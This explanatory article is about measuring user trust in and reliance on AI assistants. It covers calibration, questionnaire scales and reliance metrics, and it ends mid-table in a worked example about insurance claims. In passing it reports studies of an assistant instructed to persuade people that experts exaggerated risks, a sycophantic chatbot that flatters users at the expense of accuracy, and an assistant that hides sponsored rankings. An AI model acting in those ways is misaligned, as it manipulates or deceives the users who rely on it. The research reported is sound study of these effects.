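# How to measure whether an AI assistant earns users' trust and influence over time

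## What it means for an assistant to earn trust and influence

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, recommends decisions or carries out tasks when asked in ordinary language. People use assistants for letters, computer code, tax questions and medical worries, and they could check much of the output only by doing the work themselves. So they have to decide, mostly without thinking about it, how much to rely on the answer. Developers and employers want to know whether that reliance is growing and whether it is a good thing. Researchers encountered this problem before AI assistants existed, in autopilots, ship navigation and factory control.

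*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, begins with a standard cautionary case, in which pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing the benefit of them. Researchers call relying on a machine where it fails "misuse" and rejecting one that works "disuse".

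### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) instead defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The paper *Trust Us* connects these two much-cited definitions in a model where a person weighs their attitude against the risk they perceive, and this determines their willingness. Someone with the same opinion of an assistant throughout can therefore let it pick a restaurant but not a dose of medicine, because they see more risk in the second choice.

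Both definitions require that something be at stake, which rules out many easy studies. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's quality. The paper examines the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language models, to see whether each task takes a person real effort and whether a mistake would hurt anyone. Two or three of the seven meet both conditions.

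Reliance is the observable act of using the assistant's output in a decision or a piece of work. Lee and See place it at the end of a chain in which many other factors can intervene: beliefs about the machine shape the user's attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

People can rely on an assistant without trusting it. A call-centre clerk whose employer puts an assistant's suggested reply at the top of every ticket might think many of the replies are poor, but send them anyway because she has forty tickets to close by five o'clock and a supervisor who counts them. Mayer and colleagues describe the same thing between people. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, or because he has nobody else to work with. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical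 Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), a review of 1,156 empirical articles, accepts "reliance without trust" as a real category and treats reliance and trust as separate constructs.

People also commonly trust an assistant without using it. A home cook may be sure that the assistant would convert a recipe from cups to grams correctly, but do the sum in his head because fetching the phone with flour on his hands is more trouble than the arithmetic. Lee and See report that some industrial operators trust the automation and mean to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

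People's stated trust in an AI only partly predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants filled in a scale of trusting beliefs and intentions and also made decisions with AI advice. Their scores had a moderate correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following it. Some of the rest is surely measurement noise, but the overlap is far too small for either quantity to be used as a measure of the other. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites an older experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

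Compliance means following the assistant for reasons other than judging it right, such as habit or a default setting, though some authors use the word for reliance in general. Influence is the difference the assistant makes to what a user believes or decides, compared with what would have happened without it. If a doctor has already settled on a diagnosis and the assistant then proposes the same one, she agrees with it and may feel reassured, but the assistant hasn't changed her decision. Because users can agree with an assistant without being influenced by it, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, developed measures of influence and found that these showed differences between fields of medicine that agreement scores had missed.

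### Why more trust can be a loss

Improving users' trust in an assistant means helping them tell its good advice from its bad, which is different from increasing their general level of trust. Suppose a bookkeeper sorts 100 expenses into categories and gets 80 right on her own, while the assistant gets 70 right. If she comes to trust the assistant so much that she always takes its answer, her score falls to 70. If her mistakes and the assistant's are independent, both will be wrong on about 6 expenses, so she could get about 94 right if she always knew which of the two to believe.

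Miller (2022) argues in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that most studies of model explanations ask participants to rate their trust and count a rise as a success, although the researchers usually have no way of knowing whether participants should trust the model. If the model is poor, a good explanation should lower the rating.

Users' trust should become better calibrated, meaning that it should more closely match how often the assistant is right. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short. They also describe resolution and specificity, which matter a great deal for a general-purpose assistant. Resolution is how precisely users' trust reflects differences in ability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in quality barely changes the user's trust. Specificity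 is the degree to which users trust particular functions separately rather than the system as a whole. A user who gives one overall rating to an assistant that is excellent at grammar and weak on case law may be well calibrated on average but trust it too little on grammar and too much on case law.

The behavioural counterpart is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single score for it can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without plain-language explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score still rose because it pools both cases and participants followed more of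 the correct advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from wrong advice.

### Warranted trust

Calibration measures only whether users' trust matches a system's trustworthiness, which can happen by luck. Jacovi and Miller therefore ask what causes the trust. They call a system trustworthy if it can keep a particular "contract", their word for a stated or implied expectation, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted if this ability causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

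A polished interface can lead users to trust an assistant without warrant. Well-funded developers tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together, but the interface does nothing to make the answers correct. If a user trusts the assistant because it looks professional, that trust would stay the same if the model got worse, so it is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. The user won't be let down for now, but has no protection if the model gets worse later. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust. It expects warranted trust to be mostly appropriate but allows that appropriate trust may be unwarranted.

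Under this definition, researchers can test how much of users' trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how good the model really is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with something that always knows the answer), and measuring trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Miller describes a laboratory version of this test. Participants get to know two systems, one of which the researchers have made worse by adding random noise, and then choose which system should handle each new task without seeing its answer first. If they pick the better system more often, their trust is following quality. Miller's summary table is less careful than his design, because it counts any trust in a trustworthy system as warranted. That would include the trust of the man with the polished interface, though Miller's text keeps the condition about what causes the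 trust.

Few companies will make a product worse on purpose to see whether users notice, but they do sometimes replace the underlying model. A replacement comes close to that test if the interface stays the same and someone measures accuracy on users' real tasks before and after. If accuracy changes but trust scores stay flat, this suggests that users' trust does not depend on accuracy, although they may need some weeks to notice a change.

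### Four questions inside one claim

When a developer says that an assistant "has improved trust and influence", the claim contains four questions:

1. Did users' trust and reliance change?
2. Do they track whether the assistant is right?
3. Do users give them freely?
4. Are the results better than they would be without the assistant?

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's claims handlers use an assistant that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. Over six months, their average trust rating rises from 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5, and the share of recommendations they accept rises from 55% to 70%. The answer to each question could still be unfavorable, even though these increases look like success.

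The average may have risen only because handlers who disliked the assistant moved to other teams, not because anyone changed their mind. Or only one of the two figures may have changed, and neither can substitute for the other. Scharowski and colleagues point out that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will rely on a system, while those who watch only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it.

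Even if both changes are real, handlers may be accepting more recommendations of every kind, including wrong ones, as the participants given explanations seem to have done. Or the insurer may have made "accept" the default button in the third month. Much of the new reliance would then be compliance with the default, and it would disappear if the insurer changed the button back.

An assistant can do badly on the last question even when it does well on the other three. If it is right mainly on the simple claims that handlers already got right, they can freely trust it exactly as much as they should and still settle claims no better than before. Users can also get good results without judging when to trust the assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that users of a highly accurate system can do well by accepting everything, but doesn't call this appropriate,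 because those users are merely complying. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the same doubt about experiments in which explanations improved results, since the explanations may have helped people decide or merely persuaded them to trust the AI blindly. The difference is hard to see while the assistant stays accurate, but it shows when a new type of claim arrives that the assistant handles badly and nobody is checking.

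### What it takes to answer them

Testing whether users trust an assistant more when it is correct requires ground truth, a right answer known independently of both the user and the assistant. Old cases with settled outcomes can supply one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, observes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. In those cases, researchers can still measure the assistant's influence on the user's decision, but they can't score it as right or wrong.

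Measuring whether an assistant improves results requires comparing its users with people who do the same work without it. If claims handlers get 85% of claims right with the assistant, and similar handlers get 85% right alone, the assistant has not made them more accurate.

Measuring influence on a single decision also requires knowing the user's own view before the advice arrives. In the standard design, which researchers call a judge-advisor system, a person (the judge) answers, sees the advice, and answers again. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that without measuring performance both before and after the advice, one cannot tell whether the person relied on it or would have reached the same outcome anyway.

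| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the user |
| Right | Right | Right | The user already had the answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the user |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The user had already made the mistake |

Without the first column, the top two rows would be identical, as would the bottom two. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed a measure of reliance from this comparison and used it in a 200-participant experiment on the effect of explanations.

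The design has drawbacks. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they otherwise would, or cling to that answer. Campagner and colleagues found that people making decisions about MRI scans strongly favoured their own first judgement, which undermined the AI's potential benefit. People can also change their answer on a second look without any advice, so a careful study adds a group that answers twice unaided. The evidence also comes from a narrow set of people. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step procedure and 20 recruited novices, while only two involved people with expertise in the field or experience of such systems.

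A deployed product usually has none of these things. Its logs record what the assistant produced and what the user did next, perhaps with a rating. They seldom contain a verified right answer, and they almost never contain the answer the user would have given alone, because most people turn to an assistant before they have formed one. Once everybody has access, there is also no group working without the assistant to compare against. Jacovi and Miller describe the same tradeoff in data from real use, where the cases are realistic but may lack verified answers, and the developer cannot control which cases turn up. The insurer's 70% acceptance rate therefore helps answer only the first of the four questions, and only the half about reliance. To learn more, the insurer would need experts to re-decide a random sample of claims. It would also need to withhold the assistant from some randomly chosen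 handlers and ask others to write down their own decision before seeing the recommendation. Asking for that decision first would slow the work, and the insurer probably bought the assistant to speed it up.

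## Asking users how much they trust the assistant

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The insurer's average rating, which rose from 3.8 to 4.3, would also have come from a questionnaire. The meaning of such a rating depends on which statements users responded to and how their responses were scored.

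### The trust-in-automation scale

Researchers most often use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure people's trust in automated systems. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system". To get a single score, researchers subtract each negative rating from 8, so that a 7 for "deceptive" counts as a 1, and then average all twelve ratings.

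Researchers test a scale like this for reliability and validity. A scale is reliable if people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others that measure the same thing. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers are consistent. Values above 0.8 count as good. A scale is valid if its score measures trust, and even a highly reliable scale may measure something else.

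*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on short written scenarios. In one, an AI assistant on a comparison website had previously recommended a phone plan. Trust averaged 5.03 among participants who read that the plan was good and 3.38 among those who read that it had poor reception and too little data. In a second study, the bad assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so, and trust fell from 5.09 to 2.83. The scale's internal consistency (alpha) was 0.94 in both studies.

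Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of AI systems in use. One chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while another said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Average ratings on the seven positive statements were 4.57 for the correct chatbot and 2.00 for the incorrect one.

These results are reassuring, but the good systems were much better than the bad ones. Developers can predict without a questionnaire that users will distrust a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong. They more often want to know whether users have noticed accuracy slipping from 92% to 88%, and neither study shows that the scale would detect that.

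Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the trust and distrust statements into one score. Jian and colleagues combined them because trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites in their data, with correlations of about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70, and a statistical model with separate trust and distrust dimensions fitted the answers better than a model with a single dimension. They therefore recommend averaging each set of statements separately and advise against an overall score.

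For example, someone who happily lets a general-purpose chatbot write poems but has caught it inventing scientific references might average 6 on the trust statements and 6 on the distrust statements. A newcomer with no real opinion might average 2 on both. Their overall scores would be 4.3 and 3.7, both near the middle of the scale, although the first person knows a good deal about the chatbot and the second knows nothing.

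The case for two dimensions isn't settled. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread negatively worded statements, which could by itself produce a second dimension, and their preferred model missed one of their own benchmarks for good fit. McGrath and colleagues also found two dimensions but continued to average the ratings for all twelve statements. Since both scores come from the same answers, a developer can report them separately without collecting more data.

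The twelfth statement, "I am familiar with the system", is a problem in repeated surveys because users become more familiar with a product by using it. If their rating of that statement rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, the average of the seven positive statements goes up by almost 0.6. McGrath and colleagues also found that the statement had by far the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale.

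### Competence and goodwill

A user may think an assistant is very capable but suspect that it steers people towards its owner's products. Scales with several dimensions try to measure these judgments separately. Many draw on Mayer and colleagues, who held that people judge another party's ability, benevolence (whether it means them well) and integrity (whether it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles).

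In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people seeking health information rated whether AI assistants "are effective in providing health information", whether they are honest, and whether they are "interested in my well-being, not just their own interests". The researchers averaged all eleven items of the questionnaire into one general trust score, which doesn't show how ratings differed across these dimensions. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) scores the dimensions separately. Its participants gave an AI assistant built into an online platform an average of 4.81 out of 7 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence.

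But people may not separate all three when they judge a machine. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.966 between ratings of benevolence and integrity, after allowing for measurement error. It merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence as a separate score, called "functionality trust". The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust similarly separates performance trust from moral trust. For most products, two scores are probably enough, one for whether users think the assistant is good at the job and one for whether they think it is honest and on their side.

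The second score needs careful wording because it's unclear whose goodwill users are rating. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* asks users to rate whether the AI system "was developed with good intentions", which is a question about the company. A scandal at the company could lower that rating even if the assistant's answers stayed the same. The same questionnaire includes "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me", and the study labels the whole set of items "subjective reliance". But users who agree with that statement are only predicting what they would do.

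### Scales made for chatbots

Some researchers think a scale designed for industrial automation can't capture how people relate to something that holds a conversation. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index. Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots. They surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used an LLM. The final index has six statements, each rated from 1 to 5, with three for "closeness" (alpha = 0.89) and three for "reliance" (alpha = 0.78).

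The index has three weaknesses as a measure of earned trust. First, its two dimensions correlated at 0.94 in the confirmatory test, so people barely distinguished them. Second, the researchers dropped the only statement about whether LLMs work competently and "without hallucinations" (made-up answers that sound plausible), because it didn't belong clearly to either dimension. They argue that the other reliance statements carry the same information. Third, a person could agree with two of the closeness statements, about feeling dismay without LLMs and spending plenty of time improving one's prompts, whether or not the answers were good.

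The third weakness is that people seem to have misread one statement, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". De Duro and colleagues suspect that many respondents reacted to the first half and ignored the second. The statement stayed in the index, where agreement raises the "reliance" score, so a careful user who agrees because they check everything would count as more reliant. The researchers compared the index with personality traits and emotional distress, but not with whether people followed an LLM's advice.

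Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, object that an ordinary person with a health question can't meaningfully say whether a system "behaves in an underhanded manner", as one of Jian's statements requires. Their ten items instead concern one piece of advice that the person has just read, and cover what the person expects to happen if they follow it and how they feel about it. Trust and distrust have separate scores, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.93.

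In the test, each of 385 participants in the United Kingdom read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read AI-generated advice, chose again and filled in the scale. Kopka and colleagues report that their scale was more strongly associated with reliance than general trust scales were. That makes sense, since a person's opinion of particular advice should predict whether they follow it better than their opinion of AI in general. But participants filled in the scale after deciding, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

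### One question inside the product

Few users will rate twelve statements in the middle of a task, so companies tend to show a single question, such as "How much do you trust this assistant?", with five answer options. Researchers also use single questions. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology and a large number of single questions, many of them written for one study and never validated.

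A single question about trust can't show whether a user is worried about mistakes or about motives, and researchers have no second item to check the answer against. Slight differences in wording also make results hard to compare across products. A thumbs-up button is an even weaker measure, because it records whether the user liked one answer, and developers may also use those ratings to train the model.

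As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues propose using three statements from Jian's scale, about whether users have confidence in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. These three best tracked the full score and people's intentions. In the phone-plan scenario, they averaged 5.22 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one, a wider difference than the full scale produced. The short score also fell when the assistant hid its sponsored results, but because none of the statements mentions honesty, a developer looking only at that score couldn't tell whether users had lost faith in the assistant's competence or its honesty.

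The short scale also predicted whether participants intended to follow the assistant. Together with the other variables, it accounted for 85% of the variation in intentions. However, the assistant was imaginary, and participants rated intentions such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" in the same sitting as they rated their trust, so this mostly shows that people give similar answers to similar questions.

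The average also depends on who answers. A pop-up reaches only people who still use the product, and only those willing to respond do, so the average can rise just because distrustful users have left, as could happen with the insurer's handlers.

### Confidence in a particular answer

None of these scales can show whether users trust an assistant too much. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, researchers can't tell whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high or too low, because the two numbers are in different units. They can solve this by asking users about one answer at a time: "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0 to 100%?" They can then compare the average reply with the percentage of answers that were correct.

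Suppose users rate 100 answers and their confidence averages 80%. Experts check the answers and find 65 of them correct. The gap is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points, so users are overconfident in the assistant. With only 100 answers, the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 6 and 24 points. With 1,000 answers, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

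The average can hide larger errors that cancel out, for instance when users trust an assistant too little on grammar and too much on case law. The same 15-point gap could come from these figures:

| Topic | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50 | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
| Case law | 50 | 90% | 40% | +50 points |
| All | 100 | 80% | 65% | +15 points |

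To stop the errors cancelling out, researchers group the answers, usually by confidence, and average the size of the gaps regardless of direction. When they group by confidence, they call this average the expected calibration error. Grouping by the two topics above gives an average of 35 points.

Calibration doesn't show whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one. If 65 of 100 answers are correct, one group of users might give every answer 80%, while another averages 90% on the correct answers and 61% on the wrong ones. Both groups' average confidence is about 15 points above the assistant's accuracy, but only the second group can tell which answers are more worth checking. Researchers measure this ability, called discrimination, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% if users are guessing.

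Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) used both measures in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. Participants read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer. When participants saw the model's normal explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

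The researchers then reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model's internal confidence was low. Participants' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, so the size of the gaps may have changed, but a developer can repeat the method with any model. The experiments also show that a team could raise trust scores by making explanations longer, without improving the assistant.

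The method needs verified answers, so it only works for questions that someone can check. Asking for a percentage may also make users more careful than usual. A sensible approach is to ask users about a small random sample of answers and have experts check the same sample.

### Wide use, low trust

Large surveys of the public and of professionals cover AI in general, and they show that many people use it without trusting it much. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About two thirds reported using AI regularly and fewer than half were willing to trust it, according to *Koristimo AI mnogo više nego što mu verujemo*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir. These figures imply that at least about one respondent in six used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

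The 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a similar pattern. In a year, the share of respondents who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. These surveys don't follow the same people from year to year, so some of the change may come from differences in who responded.

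Use of AI can grow while trust in it falls, for several reasons. Using an assistant's draft takes little trust when the draft is easy to check, as when a programmer can run code to see whether it works. People can also limit AI to tasks where a mistake does little harm, and some use it because their employer expects them to. New users may be more sceptical than the early enthusiasts, which would lower average trust even if nobody changed their mind. Regular users also see more mistakes, and if they expected too much at the start, a lower rating could mean their trust has become more accurate.

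General surveys can't separate these explanations. Someone who says they distrust AI might be thinking of faked videos or job losses, and still trust the assistant that fixes their spreadsheets.

### Stated trust and actual decisions

Surveys are still the most direct way to find out how users feel about an assistant and why. With a few well-chosen questions, a developer can learn whether a claims handler accepts recommendations because they seem sound or resents them but has given up arguing, which usage logs can't show. Separate scores for competence and honesty help the developer see what kind of problem to look for, and a sudden fall in either is a reason to investigate.

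Stated trust is a poor guide to what people then do with advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which 407 adults in the United Kingdom decided on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants read an expert assessment, approved or rejected the budget the experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

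The assistant gave everyone the same arguments but came in four versions. It was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and it either did or didn't explain things in terms of the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. In each version, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Of the 291 who had approved it at first, 166 switched, while only 11 of the 116 who had rejected it switched to approving it. No group decided twice without an assistant, so it's unknown how many would have changed their minds anyway, but the imbalance is hard to explain without the assistant's arguments.

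Warmth and personal context had no detectable effect on trust or on the decisions, but they affected participants' confidence in the experts in an unexpected direction. Confidence fell by 11.5 points after participants talked to the plain assistant, by about 4 points when the assistant had only one of the two features, and by 8.2 points when it had both.

After deciding, participants filled in two trust scales. "Competent trust" predicted whether they ended up rejecting the budget, but "emotional trust", with items such as feeling comfortable about relying on the assistant, didn't. The published coefficient implies that a participant who had first approved the budget was roughly 7 percentage points more likely to switch for each extra point on the seven-point competent trust scale. Despite its name, that scale measures whether people think the assistant is honest and unbiased and has integrity,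 so the result is weak evidence that they followed the assistant because they thought it was good at the job. It's also unclear whether trust caused the switching, since people who had just switched had a reason to rate the assistant as honest.

Self-reported familiarity with AI terms also predicted whether participants rejected the budget after the conversation. Those who reported more familiarity were more likely to reject it, even though they reported less competent trust. A developer who saw only the trust scores would have taken them for the most cautious users.

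*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They measured how participants saw the chatbot, including how much they trusted it. They also measured how right participants felt in a personal conflict and whether they wanted to make amends. Labels that warned people about the chatbot changed how they saw it but not its influence on them. A team that measured only perceptions might conclude that the labels had worked.

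The flood-barrier experiment also could not show whether anyone was right to follow the assistant. Yazan and colleagues designed the task without a correct answer, so the 166 people who switched made neither a better nor a worse decision.

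## Counting when users follow advice, and whether it was right

Unlike the flood-barrier task, some tasks have a right answer. For these, researchers can mark the user's first answer, the assistant's advice and the user's final answer as right or wrong in each case, which gives eight possible patterns. Nearly every measure of reliance divides the number of cases in some of these patterns by the number in others.

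### The eight patterns

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, write each pattern as a three-digit code, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

| Code | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | The advice confirmed a right answer |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The user dropped a right answer that the advice supported |
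| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The user kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the user |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the user |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The user stayed wrong despite right advice |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The user found the right answer without help from the advice |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The user stayed wrong and the advice was wrong too |

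The codes record whether an answer was right, but not which answer it was. This doesn't matter for yes-or-no decisions, because a user and an assistant who are both wrong must have given the same answer. In a multiple-choice question, they may have chosen different wrong answers. Code 000 then covers both a user who switched to the assistant's wrong answer and a user who kept their own.

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of using these patterns in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies considered only the advice and the final answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and used only the four patterns where the user's first answer differs from the advice. The remaining two used all eight patterns and assessed whether the technology's influence on the user did good or harm.

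### Six measures

The **agreement fraction** is the share of all final answers that match the advice, such as the insurer's 70% acceptance rate. It is the easiest measure to collect because it requires neither the user's first answer nor the right answer. It doesn't show whether the advice was right or whether users would have given the same answer without it.

The **switch fraction** is the share of cases in which the user changed to the advised answer, out of those where their first answer differed from it. It leaves out cases where the user had already chosen the advised answer. But a user who switches only when the advice is right can have the same switch fraction as one who switches only when it is wrong.

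In their simplest form, **over-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that users followed, and **under-reliance** is the share of right advice that they rejected. By these definitions, a user who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as over-relying. Schemmer and colleagues object to this on ethical grounds, since it matters whether an assistant led someone into an error or merely failed to prevent one.

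Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. In their overview of the traditional view, Raees and Papangelis label code 000 (first answer, advice and final answer all wrong) as over-reliance. But their formula counts only the cases where users changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides that count by all cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

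**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** and **relative self-reliance (RSR)** separate the two skills that a user needs. Writing N011 for the number of cases with code 011, and so on:

RAIR = N011 / (N011 + N010)

RSR = N101 / (N101 + N100)

RAIR is how often users accepted a correction when they needed one, and RSR is how often they resisted wrong advice when they already had the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four patterns in which the user's first answer matches the assistant's advice. If the user keeps that answer, nobody can observe whether they relied on the advice or on themselves. If the user changes it, the researchers see this as a kind of collaboration rather than reliance.

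Excluding cases where the user and the assistant agree leaves out the harm an assistant can do by confirming a mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A user who might have spotted their own error on a second look may not take one, and neither RAIR nor RSR would change.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on a task in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. One group also saw the words that had most affected the verdict. RAIR was 29.6% without these explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference on the border of statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

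The researchers conclude that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that alone would also have lowered RSR significantly. But the data are compatible with a fall in RSR of up to about 10 points, which weakens this conclusion. To get enough wrong advice to study, the researchers also chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, although it was 86% accurate overall. The participants' final accuracy of 54% to 56% is therefore a poor guide to how well people would do with the AI in normal use.

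In other experiments the two measures have clearly moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found that explanations containing examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed out important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Both effects could be from about 1 point or less to more than 20 points, so their direction is better established than their size.

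### Who took part in the studies

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance, and eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR), and eight reported the agreement fraction. It is unfortunate that fewer studies reported under-reliance than over-reliance, since a user who ignores good advice also loses something.

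Novices in 20 of these 22 studies sorted hotel reviews, identified birds or solved mazes, usually for a small payment, and seven of the studies simulated the AI. The studies averaged 309 participants, so sample size is a smaller problem than who the participants were and what they had at stake. By contrast, a claims handler who has used the same assistant for ten months knows the work and some of the assistant's tendencies, and faces the consequences of a bad decision.

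Cabitza and colleagues pooled six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read scans, heart traces or endoscopy videos, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and decided again. When the AI contradicted them, they switched in 28% of cases, ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. The researchers conclude that these doctors lost more by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice, the opposite of the usual worry.

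Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It came to 28%, which is "poor" on their own scale. The score warrants caution because, when the doctor and the AI were both right, it counts the case as a success only if the doctor became more confident. A doctor who was right and had already given the top confidence rating could not become more confident, so that case lowers the score even though nothing went wrong.

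### A thousand claims

A worked example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the insurer tests two versions of its assistant on settled claims, where it knows whether paying or refusing was right. Handlers write down their own decision, see the recommendation and decide again. The plain version shows only the recommendation, while the confident version adds a fluent explanation of why it must be right. Each version handles 1,000 claims with the same mix:

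| Who was right before the handler saw the advice? | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both handler and assistant | 560 |
| Only the assistant | 240 |
| Only the handler | 140 |
| Neither | 60 |

Without the assistant, handlers are right on 560 + 140 = 700 claims. The assistant is right on 560 + 240 = 800. They disagree on 140 + 240 = 380. For simplicity, we assume that handlers never change a decision that the assistant agrees with.

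With the plain version, handlers switch to the right answer in 180 of the 240 claims where only the assistant is right. They keep their own answer in 70 of the 140 where only they are right. With the confident version, they switch in 216 of the 240 but keep their own answer in only 28 of the 140.

| Measure | Plain version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 87.0% | 94.8% |
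| Switch fraction | 65.8% | 86.3% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice followed) | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Under-reliance (share of right advice rejected) | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| RAIR | 75% | 90% |
| RSR | 50% | 20% |
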